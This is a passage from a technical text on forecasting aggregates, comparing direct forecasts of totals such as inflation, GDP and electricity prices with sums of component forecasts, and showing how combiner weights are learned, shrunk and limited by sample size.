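Later studies with longer records mostly reach the same conclusion. Clark, Gordon and Zaman (2023) summarise the literature in *Forecasting Core Inflation and Its Goods, Housing, and Supercore Components*, a Cleveland Fed paper published in a journal in 2025. They report that most studies find it hard to improve consistently on a direct forecast of core inflation (inflation excluding food and energy) by combining component forecasts. They use quarterly US data from 1959 to 2022 and split core inflation into goods, housing and other services, with other services making up more than half the weight.

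The preferred model is a Bayesian vector autoregression, in which every variable depends on past values of all the variables and a prior pulls the coefficients toward simple values. It contains core inflation, its three components and wage growth, and it lets the size of the shocks change over time. The model forecast the components about as well as the total and, relative to a standard single-series model, did better on the components. Yet the direct forecast of core inflation was the best, and summing the component forecasts brought no consistent benefit. This direct forecast is a version of Hendry and Hubrich's method, because the equation for core inflation includes past values of the components. The evidence therefore favours using component data to forecast the total directly over summing component forecasts.

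When a model includes a total and all its components, their effects are hard to separate. Core inflation, for example, is almost exactly a weighted sum of the three components. Clark and colleagues could estimate versions with constant coefficients but had to leave out one with richer variation over time because it became numerically unstable. If the weights are fixed, the sum is exact and the forecaster has to drop one component, as in the last equation above.

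European Central Bank researchers Chalmovianský, Porqueddu and Sokol (2020), in *Weigh(t)ing the basket*, compared a joint model of the five components with a direct model of the total, giving both the same extra predictors, such as oil prices, exchange rates and wages. They used 56 sets of data from June 2005 to March 2019, each as it stood on the forecast date, and forecast up to 36 months ahead. The point forecasts were about equally accurate, but the direct model gave better probability distributions at most horizons. In Cobb's work on GDP and consumer prices, by contrast, the summed distributions were at least as good as the direct ones.

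Apart from its effect on accuracy, summing component forecasts helps explain the total. The European Central Bank derives its official inflation projections by adding up projections of the components (ECB, 2024), which lets it show which prices drive the forecast. Chalmovianský and colleagues found that the bank staff's point forecasts were at least as accurate as those from their own models.

### Euro-area growth from 19 countries

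When the components are countries, a forecaster can fit one regression to all of them at once. Babii, Barbaglia and colleagues (2025), in *Nowcasting and aggregation*, studied this for *nowcasting*, which means estimating the current quarter's GDP growth before the official figure appears. They compared four methods:

- a regression of the total on euro-area predictors, which is the direct forecast;
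- a regression of the total on the predictors of every country, in the manner of Hendry and Hubrich;
- a separate regression for each country, followed by a weighted sum;
- a pooled regression that gives every country the same coefficients, followed by a weighted sum.

In the theory of Babii and colleagues, the forecast error has a part due to estimation, a part due to forcing different countries to share one set of coefficients, and an unpredictable part. With N countries and T periods, the pooled regression estimates its coefficients from N × T observations, so it has the smallest estimation error. Separate regressions avoid the error from shared coefficients but have to estimate N sets of them. Babii and colleagues conclude that the pooled sum always beats the direct forecast, while pooled and separate regressions can rank either way. They compare upper bounds on the errors, so their conclusion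 does not settle every practical case. They also assume that the data are independent across countries, which excludes the common factor that Granger described.

Their simulations show the trade-off. With 50 normally distributed candidate predictors, 35 periods and identical countries, the separate regressions had an MSE 52 to 61 per cent above the pooled regression's, and the direct forecast's was about 90 per cent above it. With very different countries and 100 periods, the separate regressions were 30 to 36 per cent better than the pooled one. The direct forecast was the least accurate of the four in both settings. It did beat the separate regressions with identical countries, 35 periods and 500 candidate predictors, where each country's regression can easily fit noise.

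For the real euro area, Babii and colleagues used 64 economic series and sentiment scores from news articles, and tested the nowcasts on 2016–2022. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to the direct forecast, so values below one mean the alternative was more accurate. The sums weight each country by its share of GDP in the previous quarter.

| Method | 2016–19, two months ahead | 2016–19, one month ahead | 2016–19, end of quarter | 2016–22, two months ahead | 2016–22, one month ahead | 2016–22, end of quarter |
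|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum, separate country models | 1.04 | 0.56 | 0.76 | 0.78 | 1.00 | 0.87 |
| Sum, pooled country model | 1.80 | 1.88 | 2.17 | 0.68 | 0.73 | 0.66 |
| Country data in a model of the total | 1.65 | 1.05 | 0.75 | 1.50 | 2.14 | 1.69 |

Before the pandemic, the separate models did best and the pooled model did far worse than the direct forecast, contrary to the theoretical ranking. Over the whole period, the pooled model did best. The direct forecast's root mean squared error at the end of the quarter was 0.18 for 2016–19 and 3.37 for 2016–22, so 2020–22 accounts for more than 99 per cent of its squared error over the whole period. The ranking in the right-hand half of the table therefore mostly reflects a few pandemic quarters.

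In the pooled model over the full period, using only France, Germany, Italy and Spain gave larger errors than using all 19 countries. Babii and colleagues point to the extra data for estimating the coefficients and to the early release of good surveys in small countries. Belgium, for example, publishes timely surveys and trades heavily with Germany and France. Adding all the countries' predictors to one regression for the total did poorly in most columns of the results table, so Hendry and Hubrich's method needs strict selection of predictors when there are hundreds of candidates.

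### Splitting electricity prices into slow and fast parts

Summing component forecasts has done better than forecasting the total directly for electricity prices, where the components are statistical. In *Importance of the long-term seasonal component in day-ahead electricity price forecasting revisited*, Jędrzejewski, Marcjasz and Weron (2021) forecast the price for each hour of the next day in the Nordic market and in the Chicago area of PJM, a large American market. They split the hourly series into a slow trend-seasonal part and a fast part.

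The forecast of the slow part repeats its last 24 hourly values. A regression forecasts the fast part from recent prices and from forecasts of demand and, in the Nordic case, wind power. Jędrzejewski and colleagues used a small regression with 15 coefficients and a large one with 129 coefficients that a penalty shrinks toward zero. They recalculated the split and the regressions every day from the previous 364 days, so no later prices entered the forecasts. They tested the forecasts over three years.

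With the large regression, splitting lowered the mean absolute error by 15 per cent in the Nordic market and 2 per cent in PJM, and the root mean squared error by 10 and 1 per cent. With the small regression, the mean absolute error fell by 15 per cent in the Nordic market and 7 per cent in PJM. These figures are for one of the methods tested for extracting the slow part, and the PJM gains in squared error were not statistically significant.

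The gains come partly from averaging. A series can be split into slow and fast components in many ways, and Jędrzejewski and colleagues produced 18 forecasts for each extraction method, then averaged those that had performed best in the preceding two years. The benchmark was a single model of the unsplit series, with no averaging. Forecasts from a single split still beat it in most Nordic cases, but some did worse than it in PJM, and the best split was hard to know in advance.

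This split suits the plain sum well. The two parts behave very differently, and forecasting the slow part adds little estimation error because it has no coefficients to estimate beyond the choice of smoothness.

### One model for every level

Many companies now train one *global* model on thousands of series and use it to forecast all of them. *Global tree forecasters collapse at the hierarchical aggregate* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) showed that such a model can fail completely when it also forecasts the total.

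They studied gradient-boosted trees, a popular method that adds up many small decision trees. Each tree sorts the inputs into groups and predicts one constant per group. A single tree can never predict a value above the largest outcome in its training data, and in Islam and Mohammed's tests the boosted models did not do so either. If A is the true total and c is the largest value of any single series in training, the percentage error at the total is therefore at least

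1 − c/A.

If the largest shop sells 1,000 units and all the shops together sell 8,000, the forecast of the total is at least 87.5 per cent too low. In practice the forecast is even lower, because the trees predict averages of past values. On the M5 data, a public collection of 30,490 Walmart sales series, the model's forecast of the monthly total was about 1/496 of the true value. On Australian tourism data the error was 96 per cent. In a simulation, the error was already 34 per cent when the total was only 1.15 times the largest series.

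Deeper trees, longer histories and richer inputs did not help. Training on the subtotals and totals as well cut the tourism error to 14 per cent but left an error of 69 per cent on M5, where the single grand-total series carries almost no weight among 30,490 others. Dividing each series by its own average before training cut the one-step error on M5 to 8 per cent, and predicting the change from the same month a year earlier cut it to 10 per cent. Even then, the trees forecast the total only about as accurately as repeating last year's value.

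Summing avoids the failure because the model forecasts only series of the size it was trained on. A direct model fitted to the total's own history avoids it too, so the finding doesn't count against direct forecasts in general. But it makes the plain sum the safer default for anyone with a single tree model and no separate model of the total. Summed tree forecasts also have a weakness. Islam and Mohammed, citing Ma and Fildes, report that the leading M5 methods were unreliable at the upper levels from one test period to the next, because errors in the individual series rose and fell together.

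### Conditions that favour the sum

Summing component forecasts works better at short horizons. In the individual countries that Chalmovianský and colleagues studied, the component model mostly gave better point forecasts at very short horizons, while the direct model otherwise did as well or slightly better. They also describe earlier work on the euro area in which summing forecasts of price components was more accurate at shorter horizons and forecasting the total directly was more accurate at longer ones. One likely reason is that a component's recent past, such as a jump in food prices, is much more useful for predicting the next month than the next year. At the longer horizon, most of the error comes from shocks that no model could predict, and the extra coefficients in the component models still add estimation error.

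Component models need to account for the movements that components share. When Chalmovianský and colleagues replaced the joint model of the components with a separate model for each, the forecasts were always less accurate, even though every model had the same outside predictors. Espasa and Mayo-Burgos, whom they cite, argue that splitting a price index improves the forecast of the total only if the component models account for what the components have in common. The separate country models that did well before the pandemic are a partial exception, but several of their predictors, including financial prices, were the same for every country and could have reflected news that affected them all.

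A forecaster can check for missed common movements by dividing the variance of the summed forecast's past out-of-sample errors by the sum of the component error variances. Uncorrelated errors would give a ratio near one. In the earlier example of ten components with correlations of 0.3, the ratio is 3.7. Unforeseeable common shocks also raise the ratio, so a high value alone is not a reason to reject the sum. But if the direct forecast had clearly smaller errors over the same periods, the total's history probably contains something predictable that the sub-models miss.

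## How are weights on component forecasts learned?

To learn the weights of a linear combiner, the forecaster usually runs a least-squares regression of past totals on the forecasts that the sub-models made for those periods:

yₜ = a + b₁f₁ₜ + … + bₖfₖₜ + eₜ.

The regression uses only past totals as outcomes, so it works for statistical components, such as a trend, as well as real ones, such as regions.

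The same regression has a second form that is easier to interpret. Let S be the plain sum of the component forecasts and u = y − S its error. Subtracting S from both sides gives

uₜ = a + c₁f₁ₜ + … + cₖfₖₜ + eₜ, where cᵢ = bᵢ − 1.

The errors eₜ are the same as before, so least squares gives the same answer in both forms. The combined forecast is

ŷ = S + (a + c₁f₁ + … + cₖfₖ).

The combiner therefore starts from the plain sum and learns a correction to it from the sum's past errors.

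### When there is nothing to correct

The plain sum is the best linear combiner if its error has a mean of zero and is uncorrelated with every component forecast. The best correction satisfies, for every component i,

cov(fᵢ, u) = c₁cov(fᵢ, f₁) + … + cₖcov(fᵢ, fₖ).

If every covariance on the left is zero, setting every c to zero solves the equations. The best constant is then the mean of u, which is also zero. If u is correlated with any of the forecasts, at least one c must be nonzero, and the correction lowers the MSE.

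Component forecasts that are conditional expectations given the same data always meet this condition, because their errors are uncorrelated with anything computed from those data, including the forecasts themselves. But the condition can also hold when the forecasts are far from the best possible. For example, if none of the regional sub-models for electricity demand uses the weather forecast, the weather forecast may predict the sum's error very well while the component forecasts do not predict it at all. No set of weights would help in that case, and the forecaster would have to improve the sub-models.

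To check the condition, a forecaster can regress u on the component forecasts and test whether the constant and all the c's are jointly zero. For forecasts more than one period ahead, the errors of successive forecasts overlap, so the test needs standard errors that allow for serial correlation.

### Reading the weights

Suppose that

y = f₁ + 0.5f₂ + e,

where f₁ and f₂ have means of zero and are uncorrelated with each other and with e, Var(f₂) = 4 and Var(e) = 9. The plain sum has the error u = e − 0.5f₂, so its MSE is 9 + 0.25 × 4 = 10. The covariance of u with f₂ is −0.5 × 4 = −2, and dividing it by the variance of f₂ gives c₂ = −0.5. The best weights are therefore 1 and 0.5, and they reduce the MSE to 9. The root mean squared error falls by 5 per cent, from 3.16 to 3.

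Leaving f₂ out altogether also gives an MSE of 10, so any weight on f₂ between zero and one beats both the plain sum and dropping the forecast. With uncorrelated forecasts and no bias, the most that reweighting can gain is

c₁²Var(f₁) + … + cₖ²Var(fₖ).

A wrong weight on a forecast that hardly varies therefore adds very little to the MSE. If Var(f₂) were 0.4 instead of 4, the best weights would lower the MSE by only 0.1. In practice, estimating the weights from a limited record reduces this gain.

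When all the weights equal one, the intercept is the plain sum's average error. With other weights, it also offsets the change they make to the forecast's average level. For example, if a forecast averages 100 and has a weight of 0.8, an intercept of 20 turns a forecast of 150 into 140 and a forecast of 50 into 60, so each moves a fifth of the way toward the average. Without the intercept, a weight of 0.8 would cut every forecast by 20 per cent.

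Besides damping a forecast that swings too widely, the regression can give a weight above one to a forecast that reacts too little or that carries information about other components. When the forecasts are uncorrelated, the best weight on the first is

b₁ = cov(f₁, x₁)/Var(f₁) + cov(f₁, x₂)/Var(f₁) + … + cov(f₁, xₖ)/Var(f₁).

The first term in the weight on component 1's forecast is the slope from regressing component 1 on that forecast, and the other terms measure how well the forecast predicts the other components. If the slope is 0.8 on its own component and 0.4 on a neighbouring one, the forecast gets a weight of 1.2 even though it overreacts. The weights therefore don't measure how good the sub-models are. They don't measure a component's importance either, because a large component already has large forecasts.

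The earlier example of 1,000 components with a weak shared factor is an extreme case, because every sub-model reacts too little. Estimating 1,000 separate weights is infeasible, but a forecaster can give all the components one shared weight by regressing the total on the plain sum. The best shared weight, about 11.7, lowers the MSE from the plain sum's 10,240 to about 6,370. The direct forecast's MSE is still much lower, at 3,460, but a combiner can also take a direct forecast as an extra input.

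### Constraints for rivals and for parts

Most of the theory of learned weights concerns rival forecasts of the same quantity, and some of its standard rules do not suit components. In 1984 Granger and Ramanathan proposed three regressions that are still the starting point:

- method A has free weights and no intercept;
- method B has no intercept and forces the weights to sum to one;
- method C has free weights and an intercept.

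Method A can correct a bias only by rescaling the forecasts. Method B gives the same weights as an older formula that minimises the variance of the combined error. Method C is the regression at the start of this section, and it suits components best because it can correct both the level and the weights. *A theoretical comparison of weight constraints in forecast combination and model averaging* (Zou, Vasnev and colleagues, 2025) confirms that method C always fits the training data at least as well as A, and A at least as well as B, because C is the least restricted and B the most.

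Unbiased rivals need weights that sum to one, while unbiased components need a weight of one each. The reason lies in the combined errors. If w₁, …, wₖ are weights on rival forecasts of y, the error is

y − ŷ = (1 − w₁ − … − wₖ)y + w₁(y − f₁) + … + wₖ(y − fₖ).

Weights that sum to one remove the first term, which would otherwise leave part of the total itself in the error. For components, the corresponding equation is

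y − ŷ = (x₁ − f₁) + … + (xₖ − fₖ) + (1 − b₁)f₁ + … + (1 − bₖ)fₖ − a.

Here the leftover terms vanish only if each weight equals one. If the weights sum to one instead, an intercept can correct the forecast's average level but not its response to changes. When the forecasts for two regions both rise by 10, the total should rise by 20, but the combined forecast rises by only 10.

Weights based on past accuracy also fail for components. Competing forecasts of the same quantity are commonly weighted in inverse proportion to their past MSE, with the weights scaled to sum to one. If a large region has a forecast of 1,000 and a typical error of 50, and a small one has a forecast of 10 and a typical error of 1, this method gives the large region a weight of about 0.0004, and the forecast of the total is about 10 instead of 1,010.

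Su, Guo and Zhang (2026), in *Regularized Ensemble Forecasting for Learning Weights from Historical and Current Forecasts*, also give a lower weight to any forecast that is far from the average of the others. This worked well for combining competing forecasts of the same quantity, in tests on Walmart sales and the American economy. But component forecasts, such as those for rent and food, should differ because they predict different quantities.

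Forbidding negative weights is more reasonable for components than for rival forecasts of the same quantity, because a higher forecast for one region should normally raise the forecast of the total. The rule also helps when component forecasts move closely together, because least squares then cannot easily separate their effects and may give one a large positive weight and another a large negative one. For rival forecasts, Wang and colleagues describe studies from 1992 in which non-negative weights were at least as accurate as the equal-weight average and more accurate than the other regressions.

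The rule excludes some useful corrections, such as a negative weight on a forecast that signals an error in another. It also tends to set some weights to exactly zero, in which case the component's average still enters through the intercept but its forecast has no influence. In the version that Zou and colleagues study, the weights also cannot exceed one, which rules out the weight of two that was best in Nguyen and colleagues' second experiment, where only one sub-model had access to the hidden factor.

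One of Zou and colleagues' simulations happens to be a component problem. They gave each of eleven models a different group of at most four predictors out of 42. When the predictors are unrelated, each model forecasts a separate part of the outcome. The noise in the outcome had a variance of 1, so no method could do much better than an average squared error of 1. With 10,000 observations and only eleven weights, the training errors should be close to the errors on new data:

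| Rule for the weights | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| No restriction, no intercept | 1.006 |
| Each weight between zero and one | 1.008 |
| Weights sum to one | 1.036 |
| Both rules | 6.097 |

The method in the last row is the most common choice for combining rival forecasts of the same quantity, but here its error was six times as large. Requiring the weights to sum to one did little harm on its own, probably because least squares could meet that requirement by putting large negative weights on forecasts that hardly varied.

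In general, tighter rules on the weights make the combined forecast more biased and less variable. In these simulations, free weights usually had lower error on new data, except when the models shared predictors that often had extreme values. In those cases, applying both rules gave lower error.

Zou and colleagues also propose a way to choose the rule from the data. They split the observations into three parts, fit the models on the first and the weights on the second under each rule, and use the errors on the third to build prediction intervals. They then choose the rule with the shortest interval. Their split is random, but with time series the three parts should follow one another in time, so that no model is fitted to future data.

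### Shrinking toward the plain sum

Shrinkage is a softer alternative to fixed rules. *Ridge regression* adds a penalty to the sum of squared errors, so that the weights move away from a target only if the data give enough reason. The textbook version has a target of zero and chooses a and the b's to minimise

Σₜ(yₜ − a − b₁f₁ₜ − … − bₖfₖₜ)² + λ(b₁² + … + bₖ²).

The number λ sets the strength of the penalty. When λ is zero, the result is least squares. As λ grows, all the weights approach zero and the forecast approaches the historical mean of the total. A sceptical forecaster of a sum would rather fall back on the plain sum, which means a target of one:

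Σₜ(yₜ − a − b₁f₁ₜ − … − bₖfₖₜ)² + λ[(b₁ − 1)² + … + (bₖ − 1)²].

In terms of the sum's error, this is

Σₜ(uₜ − a − c₁f₁ₜ − … − cₖfₖₜ)² + λ(c₁² + … + cₖ²),

which is an ordinary ridge regression of u on the forecasts, so standard software can fit it. As λ grows, the forecast approaches the plain sum plus its average past error.

The target makes a large difference in the worked example. Suppose Var(f₁) is also 4, data is plentiful, and λ is large enough to move the weights halfway from their least-squares values to the target. With a target of one, the weights are 1 and 0.75 and the MSE is 9.25, so the combiner achieves three quarters of the possible gain. With a target of zero, the weights are 0.5 and 0.25 and the MSE is 10.25, which is worse than the plain sum.

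For rivals, the natural target is a weight of 1/k each, which gives the equal-weight average. Su and colleagues keep the squared penalty but let the forecaster choose any set of prior weights as the target. Penalizing absolute values instead of squares gives a *lasso*, which sets many of the c's to exactly zero. The combiner would then correct only a few components and leave the rest with a weight of one.

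The penalty depends on the units of measurement. Ridge moves the weight on a forecast with a small variance closer to the target than the weight on one with a large variance, so forecasters often divide each forecast by its standard deviation. In the first form of the regression, this changes the target, because a weight of one on the original forecast becomes a weight equal to the standard deviation on the rescaled one. In the regression of u, the target stays zero in any units.

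Nguyen and colleagues apply ridge to a whole hierarchy by regressing each series, including the components, on all the forecasts. They shrink the weights toward zero, but suggest first subtracting each series' historical mean so that heavy shrinkage pulls the forecasts toward those means. All the regressions must use the same λ so that the component forecasts still add up to the forecast of the total. With a common λ, each ridge forecast is the same linear function of its series' past outcomes, which preserves the sum.

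### Training on forecasts made in advance

Training a combiner on the sub-models' in-sample fits hides the faults that it should correct.

Suppose a component is pure noise with a variance of 1, and a sub-model tries to predict it from 20 irrelevant predictors. Least squares on 40 periods will seem to explain about half the variance. Regressing the component on these fitted values gives a weight of exactly one, because least squares makes the residuals uncorrelated with the fitted values. A combiner trained on them would therefore apply no correction to the sub-model. On new data, if the predictors are independent and normally distributed, the forecasts have a variance of about 1.05 and no relation to the outcome. Using them with a weight of one gives an MSE of about 2.05 for this component, compared with 1 for ignoring them.

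The problem is worse when the sub-models are of different types. A flexible model can follow its training data almost perfectly, while a simple one cannot, so in-sample fits favour the flexible model whether or not it forecasts better.

The remedy, training the combiner on out-of-sample forecasts, is called *stacking*. *Multi-layer Stack Ensembles for Time Series Forecasting* (2025) describes a scheme that repeatedly holds back the end of the series. With 120 months of data, windows of 12 months and three rounds, it works as follows:

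1. Fit every sub-model on months 1–84 and forecast months 85–96.
2. Refit on months 1–96 and forecast months 97–108.
3. Refit on months 1–108 and forecast months 109–120.
4. Train the combiner on the 36 months of forecasts and outcomes.

These 36 rows mix forecasts made one month ahead with forecasts made twelve months ahead. Long-horizon forecasts usually vary less and have larger errors, so they may need different weights, but the scheme gives only three rows for each horizon. Moving the starting point forward one month at a time, a procedure called a *rolling origin*, gives many more rows per horizon but requires many more refits. A twelve-month forecast made in month 96 can use only weights learned from twelve-month forecasts made by month 84, because the outcomes of later ones are not yet known.

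At each step, the training window can grow or keep a fixed length. *The cost of ensembling* (2025), a study of retail forecasting, reports that most practitioners prefer a growing window, especially for short series, because it uses all the history. But the early forecasts then come from sub-models fitted on little data, so they are noisier than today's, and the learned weights may shrink today's forecasts too much. A fixed window avoids this if the final sub-models use a window of the same length.

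### Assemblage regression

Goulet Coulombe and his co-authors developed a combiner for inflation that brings together non-negative weights, a sum-to-one rule and shrinkage. They set out the method in *Maximally Forward-Looking Core Inflation* (Goulet Coulombe, Klieber and colleagues, 2024) and call it *assemblage regression*, to distinguish putting parts together from averaging several estimates of the same thing. Its inputs are the observed inflation rates of the components, not forecasts of them. Let πᵢₜ be the latest inflation rate of component i, measured over three months, and let ωᵢ be its official weight in the price index. The method chooses the weights wᵢ to minimise

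Σₜ(average headline inflation over the next h months − w₁π₁ₜ − … − wₖπₖₜ)² + λ[(w₁ − ω₁)² + … + (wₖ − ωₖ)²],

where every wᵢ is at least zero and the weights sum to one. Headline inflation is the inflation rate of the whole index.

The sum-to-one rule is reasonable here because the inputs are rates. If every price rises by 3 per cent, the index rises by 3 per cent. The official weight ωᵢ corresponds to a weight of one in a plain sum. If component i is defined as ωᵢπᵢ, a learned weight wᵢ on its inflation rate is the same as a weight b = wᵢ/ωᵢ on the component, so halving food's official weight means giving the food component a weight of 0.5. As λ grows, the forecast approaches the current headline rate, which is what a plain sum would give if each sub-model predicted that its component's inflation would stay the same. Assemblage regression therefore amounts to a learned combiner, shrunk toward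 the plain sum, on top of sub-models that predict no change in inflation.

Goulet Coulombe and colleagues chose the official weights rather than equal weights as the target because statistical offices split some categories into many more items than others. Equal weights would favour those categories regardless of how much people spend on them. To choose λ, they divide the training data into ten consecutive blocks, leave out one block at a time, and pick the value that gives the best predictions for the omitted blocks. Inflation is persistent, so leaving out random months would make the model look more accurate than it is and lead to a λ that is too small.

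The test of the method used the US price index for personal consumption, with 15, 50 and 215 components and a rolling training window of 20 years. The benchmark was a regression on current headline inflation, core inflation and a trimmed mean, which drops the most extreme price changes each month. The table gives root mean squared errors relative to that benchmark.

| Method | 2010–19, 1 month ahead | 2010–19, 6 months ahead | 2010–19, 12 months ahead | 2020–23, 1 month ahead | 2020–23, 6 months ahead | 2020–23, 12 months ahead |
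|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 components | 1.02 | 1.08 | 1.13 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.63 |
| 50 components | 0.99 | 1.10 | 1.14 | 0.87 | 0.80 | 0.75 |
| 215 components | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.19 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| Benchmark without its intercept | 1.00 | 1.03 | 1.03 | 0.91 | 0.79 | 0.80 |

In the calm years before the pandemic, the learned component weights mostly did worse than the benchmark. From 2020 they did much better, but part of the gain came from leaving out the intercept (last row), which pulled the benchmark toward the low inflation of earlier years. Twelve months ahead, the component weights were 6 to 21 per cent more accurate than the benchmark without an intercept. Six months ahead, only the version with 15 components clearly beat that benchmark. The later test covers only one surge in inflation, and its 48 months contain only about four separate twelve-month periods. Because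 the benchmark mixes headline inflation with core measures, none of these figures isolates the gain over official weights alone.

The weights learned on data up to 2019 excluded energy, halved the weight on food goods and raised the weight on health and other services. The items that gained weight tended to have more persistent inflation. The weights therefore reflect how well a component's current inflation predicts future headline inflation, which the no-change sub-models do not capture.

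A second version was more accurate in most cases. Each month it sorts the components by their price changes and assigns a weight to each position in the ranking, so a component's weight can change from month to month. For forecasts twelve months ahead, its relative errors were 0.84 to 0.98 before the pandemic and 0.56 to 0.62 afterwards.

*The role of inflation subcomponents* (Greso and Klieber, 2024), a follow-up for the Austrian central bank, applied both versions to the euro area and its seven largest economies, forecasting twelve months ahead with 55 to 92 components. The main benchmark was a similar combination of headline and core inflation without an intercept. From 2010 to 2019, the component version's errors were 10 to 30 per cent smaller than the benchmark's in all eight cases. Adding an intercept made the benchmark as good as the component version in Germany and better in Austria.

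From 2020 to March 2024, the component version beat the main benchmark in six of the eight cases, with the largest gain, 30 per cent, in the Netherlands. The two tied in Italy, and in France the component version's error was 20 per cent larger. In Belgium, the benchmark with an intercept was more accurate than both versions. Greso and Klieber attribute this mainly to the rebound in inflation in late 2023.

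## How much past data does a learned combiner need?

A learned combiner is more accurate than the plain sum only if the possible gain from better weights exceeds the loss from estimating them. The loss depends mainly on p, the number of component forecasts, and T, the number of past periods with both forecasts and outcomes. In the worked example above, the best weights lower the MSE from 10 to 9. With two forecasts, estimated weights start to beat the plain sum at about 31 periods. With ten forecasts and the same possible gain, the combiner would need about 111 periods.

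### The cost of estimating the weights

Suppose that in every period

y = a + b₁f₁ + … + bₚfₚ + e,

where e has a mean of zero and a variance of s² and is independent of the forecasts. Then s² is the MSE with the best weights. Suppose also that the forecasts are normally distributed and that different periods are independent. The forecaster estimates a and the b's by least squares from T periods and applies them to a new one. The expected squared error has three parts:

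- s², from the new period's own e, which no choice of weights can remove;
- s²/T, because the estimated level contains the average of T past errors;
- s² × p(T + 1)/[T(T − p − 2)], because the estimated weights are slightly wrong, and their errors multiply the distance between the new forecasts and their past averages.

The last part combines two facts. The past averages are themselves estimates, so the distance has a variance (T + 1)/T times that of the forecasts. The weight errors depend on the inverse of the forecasts' sample sums of squares and products, and for normal data the mean of that inverse is Σ⁻¹/(T − p − 2), where Σ is the true covariance matrix. Multiplying by Σ cancels it and leaves p/(T − p − 2). Adding the three parts gives

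MSE = s² × (T + 1)(T − 2) / [T(T − p − 2)].

*Designing for Prediction* (Tipton, 2026), a paper on how large a study must be to predict an outcome, gives an equivalent formula. With no forecasts (p = 0), the formula reduces to s²(T + 1)/T, the error of predicting with a past average. As T falls toward p + 2, the error grows without limit.

In the example, s² is 9 and p is 2. With 20 periods of past data, the combiner's MSE is 10.6, worse than the plain sum's 10. The combiner's MSE first drops below 10 at 31 periods. At 60 periods it is 9.5, a reduction of about half the possible gain.

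If the forecasts have means of zero and the sum has no bias, the forecaster can leave out the intercept. *Teacher Supervision, Fixed Representations and Calibration* (2026) proves that the extra MSE is then s²p/(T − p − 1), which moves the break-even point in the example to T = 21. Real component forecasts rarely have means of zero, so the intercept is usually needed.

To find the break-even point in other cases, let g be the plain sum's excess MSE as a fraction of s². In the example g is 1/9. The combiner wins when T is larger than about

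p + 2 + (p + 1)/g.

The table gives the number of past periods at which the combiner starts to win.

| Plain sum's MSE above that of the best weights | 2 forecasts | 5 forecasts | 10 forecasts | 20 forecasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 per cent | 64 | 127 | 232 | 442 |
| 10 per cent | 34 | 67 | 122 | 232 |
| 25 per cent | 16 | 31 | 56 | 106 |
| 50 per cent | 10 | 19 | 34 | 64 |

Small errors in the weights are hardly worth correcting, because the gain from correcting them depends on the square of the error. If the best weight on f₂ in the example were 0.9 instead of 0.5, the possible gain would fall from 1 to 0.04. The combiner would then need about 680 periods to break even, or more than 56 years of monthly forecasts.

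None of this is visible in the training data. Suppose the plain sum already has the best weights, with an MSE of 9, but a forecaster still estimates weights for ten forecasts from 60 periods. The regression's MSE on those 60 periods averages 7.35, which looks like an 18 per cent improvement. On new data it averages 11.1, 23 per cent higher than the plain sum's.

Shrinking a learned combiner toward the plain sum reduces estimation error faster than it reduces the possible gain. Applying half of the estimated correction keeps three quarters of the possible gain, as in the earlier ridge example, but adds only a quarter as much MSE from estimation error. With two forecasts and 20 periods, the MSE is then 9.7, compared with 10.6 for the full correction and 10 for the plain sum. If the plain sum needed no correction, applying half of the estimated one would still raise the MSE, but by a quarter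 as much as applying all of it.

The formula understates how much estimating the weights adds to the error when the forecasts are skewed, with a few values far above the rest, as sales and electricity prices often are. The periods with those high values then largely determine the weights. Tipton's efficiency figures for 100 observations and ten predictors imply that estimation raises the MSE by about 13 per cent with normally distributed predictors, 17 per cent with skewed ones, and 23 per cent with predictors that are both skewed and strongly correlated. Tipton's remedy is to transform the predictors, for example by taking logarithms, but this suits a combiner of components badly because a linear rule in the logarithms no longer includes the plain sum as a special case.

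### Which periods count

Because the combiner has to train on out-of-sample forecasts, T is smaller than the length of the series. If the sub-models need the first 80 of 120 months for fitting, only 40 remain for the combiner. With T = 40, the combiner in the example has an MSE of 9.7 for two forecasts and 12.5 for ten.

Longer horizons leave even fewer forecasts with known outcomes. The first twelve-month forecast, made in month 80, is for month 92, so the 120 months contain only 29. Forecasts made in neighbouring months also share eleven of the twelve monthly shocks that cause their errors, so their errors are nearly the same. If the component forecasts have a correlation of 0.9 from one month to the next, the variance of the estimated weights is about eight times what it would be with independent errors, so the 29 forecasts contain about as much information as four independent ones.

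Outcomes can also arrive late or change after publication. *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes* (Kim, Byun and colleagues, 2026) corrected the day-ahead electricity demand forecasts that grid operators publish for seven European zones. The operators release provisional demand figures first and settled ones months later. The correction improved forecasts of settled demand in only four zones when it learned from provisional figures, but in all seven when it learned from settled figures, even if those arrived 30 days late. Recent periods with only provisional outcomes may therefore be less useful to a combiner than older ones with final outcomes.

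### Forecasts that move together

Strong correlation between component forecasts makes the individual weights erratic. With two forecasts of equal variance Var(f) and a correlation of ρ between them, the variance of each estimated weight is

s² / [Var(f) × (1 − ρ²) × (T − 4)].

In the example, each forecast has a variance of 4 and the record covers 60 periods. The standard error of a weight is then 0.20 when the forecasts are uncorrelated, 0.64 when their correlation ρ is 0.95 and 1.4 when ρ is 0.99. A shorter record also raises the standard error. With 20 periods and uncorrelated forecasts, it is 0.375, so the estimated weight on f₂, whose best value is 0.5, falls outside the range from zero to one about one time in six.

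Yet the formula for the expected MSE does not contain ρ. As Tipton explains for normal predictors, least squares gives the same predictions if the forecaster replaces the predictors with combinations of them, such as f₁ + f₂ and f₁ − f₂. The errors in the two weights also offset each other. If the best weights are 1 and 0.5 and the estimates are 1.64 and −0.14, both sets of weights raise the total by 15 when both forecasts rise by 10.

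The offsetting lasts only while the forecasts move together. If a local heatwave raises only the first region's forecast by 10, the total should rise by 10, but the estimated weights raise it by 16.4. If the correlation was 0.95 during the 60 training periods and then disappeared, the combiner's expected MSE would rise from 9.5 to about 12.5, while the plain sum's would stay at 10.

Rival forecasts of the same quantity are especially prone to this problem because they share most of their errors. Kim and colleagues, drawing on work by Radchenko and others, note that the best weight on the less accurate of two rivals becomes negative once the correlation of their errors exceeds the ratio of the smaller error standard deviation to the larger. If the standard deviations are 1 and 0.9, that threshold is 0.9, and the less accurate forecast gets a weight of 0.16 at a correlation of 0.85 but −0.45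 at 0.95. So a small mistake in estimating the correlation can reverse the sign of a weight.

### When the best weights change

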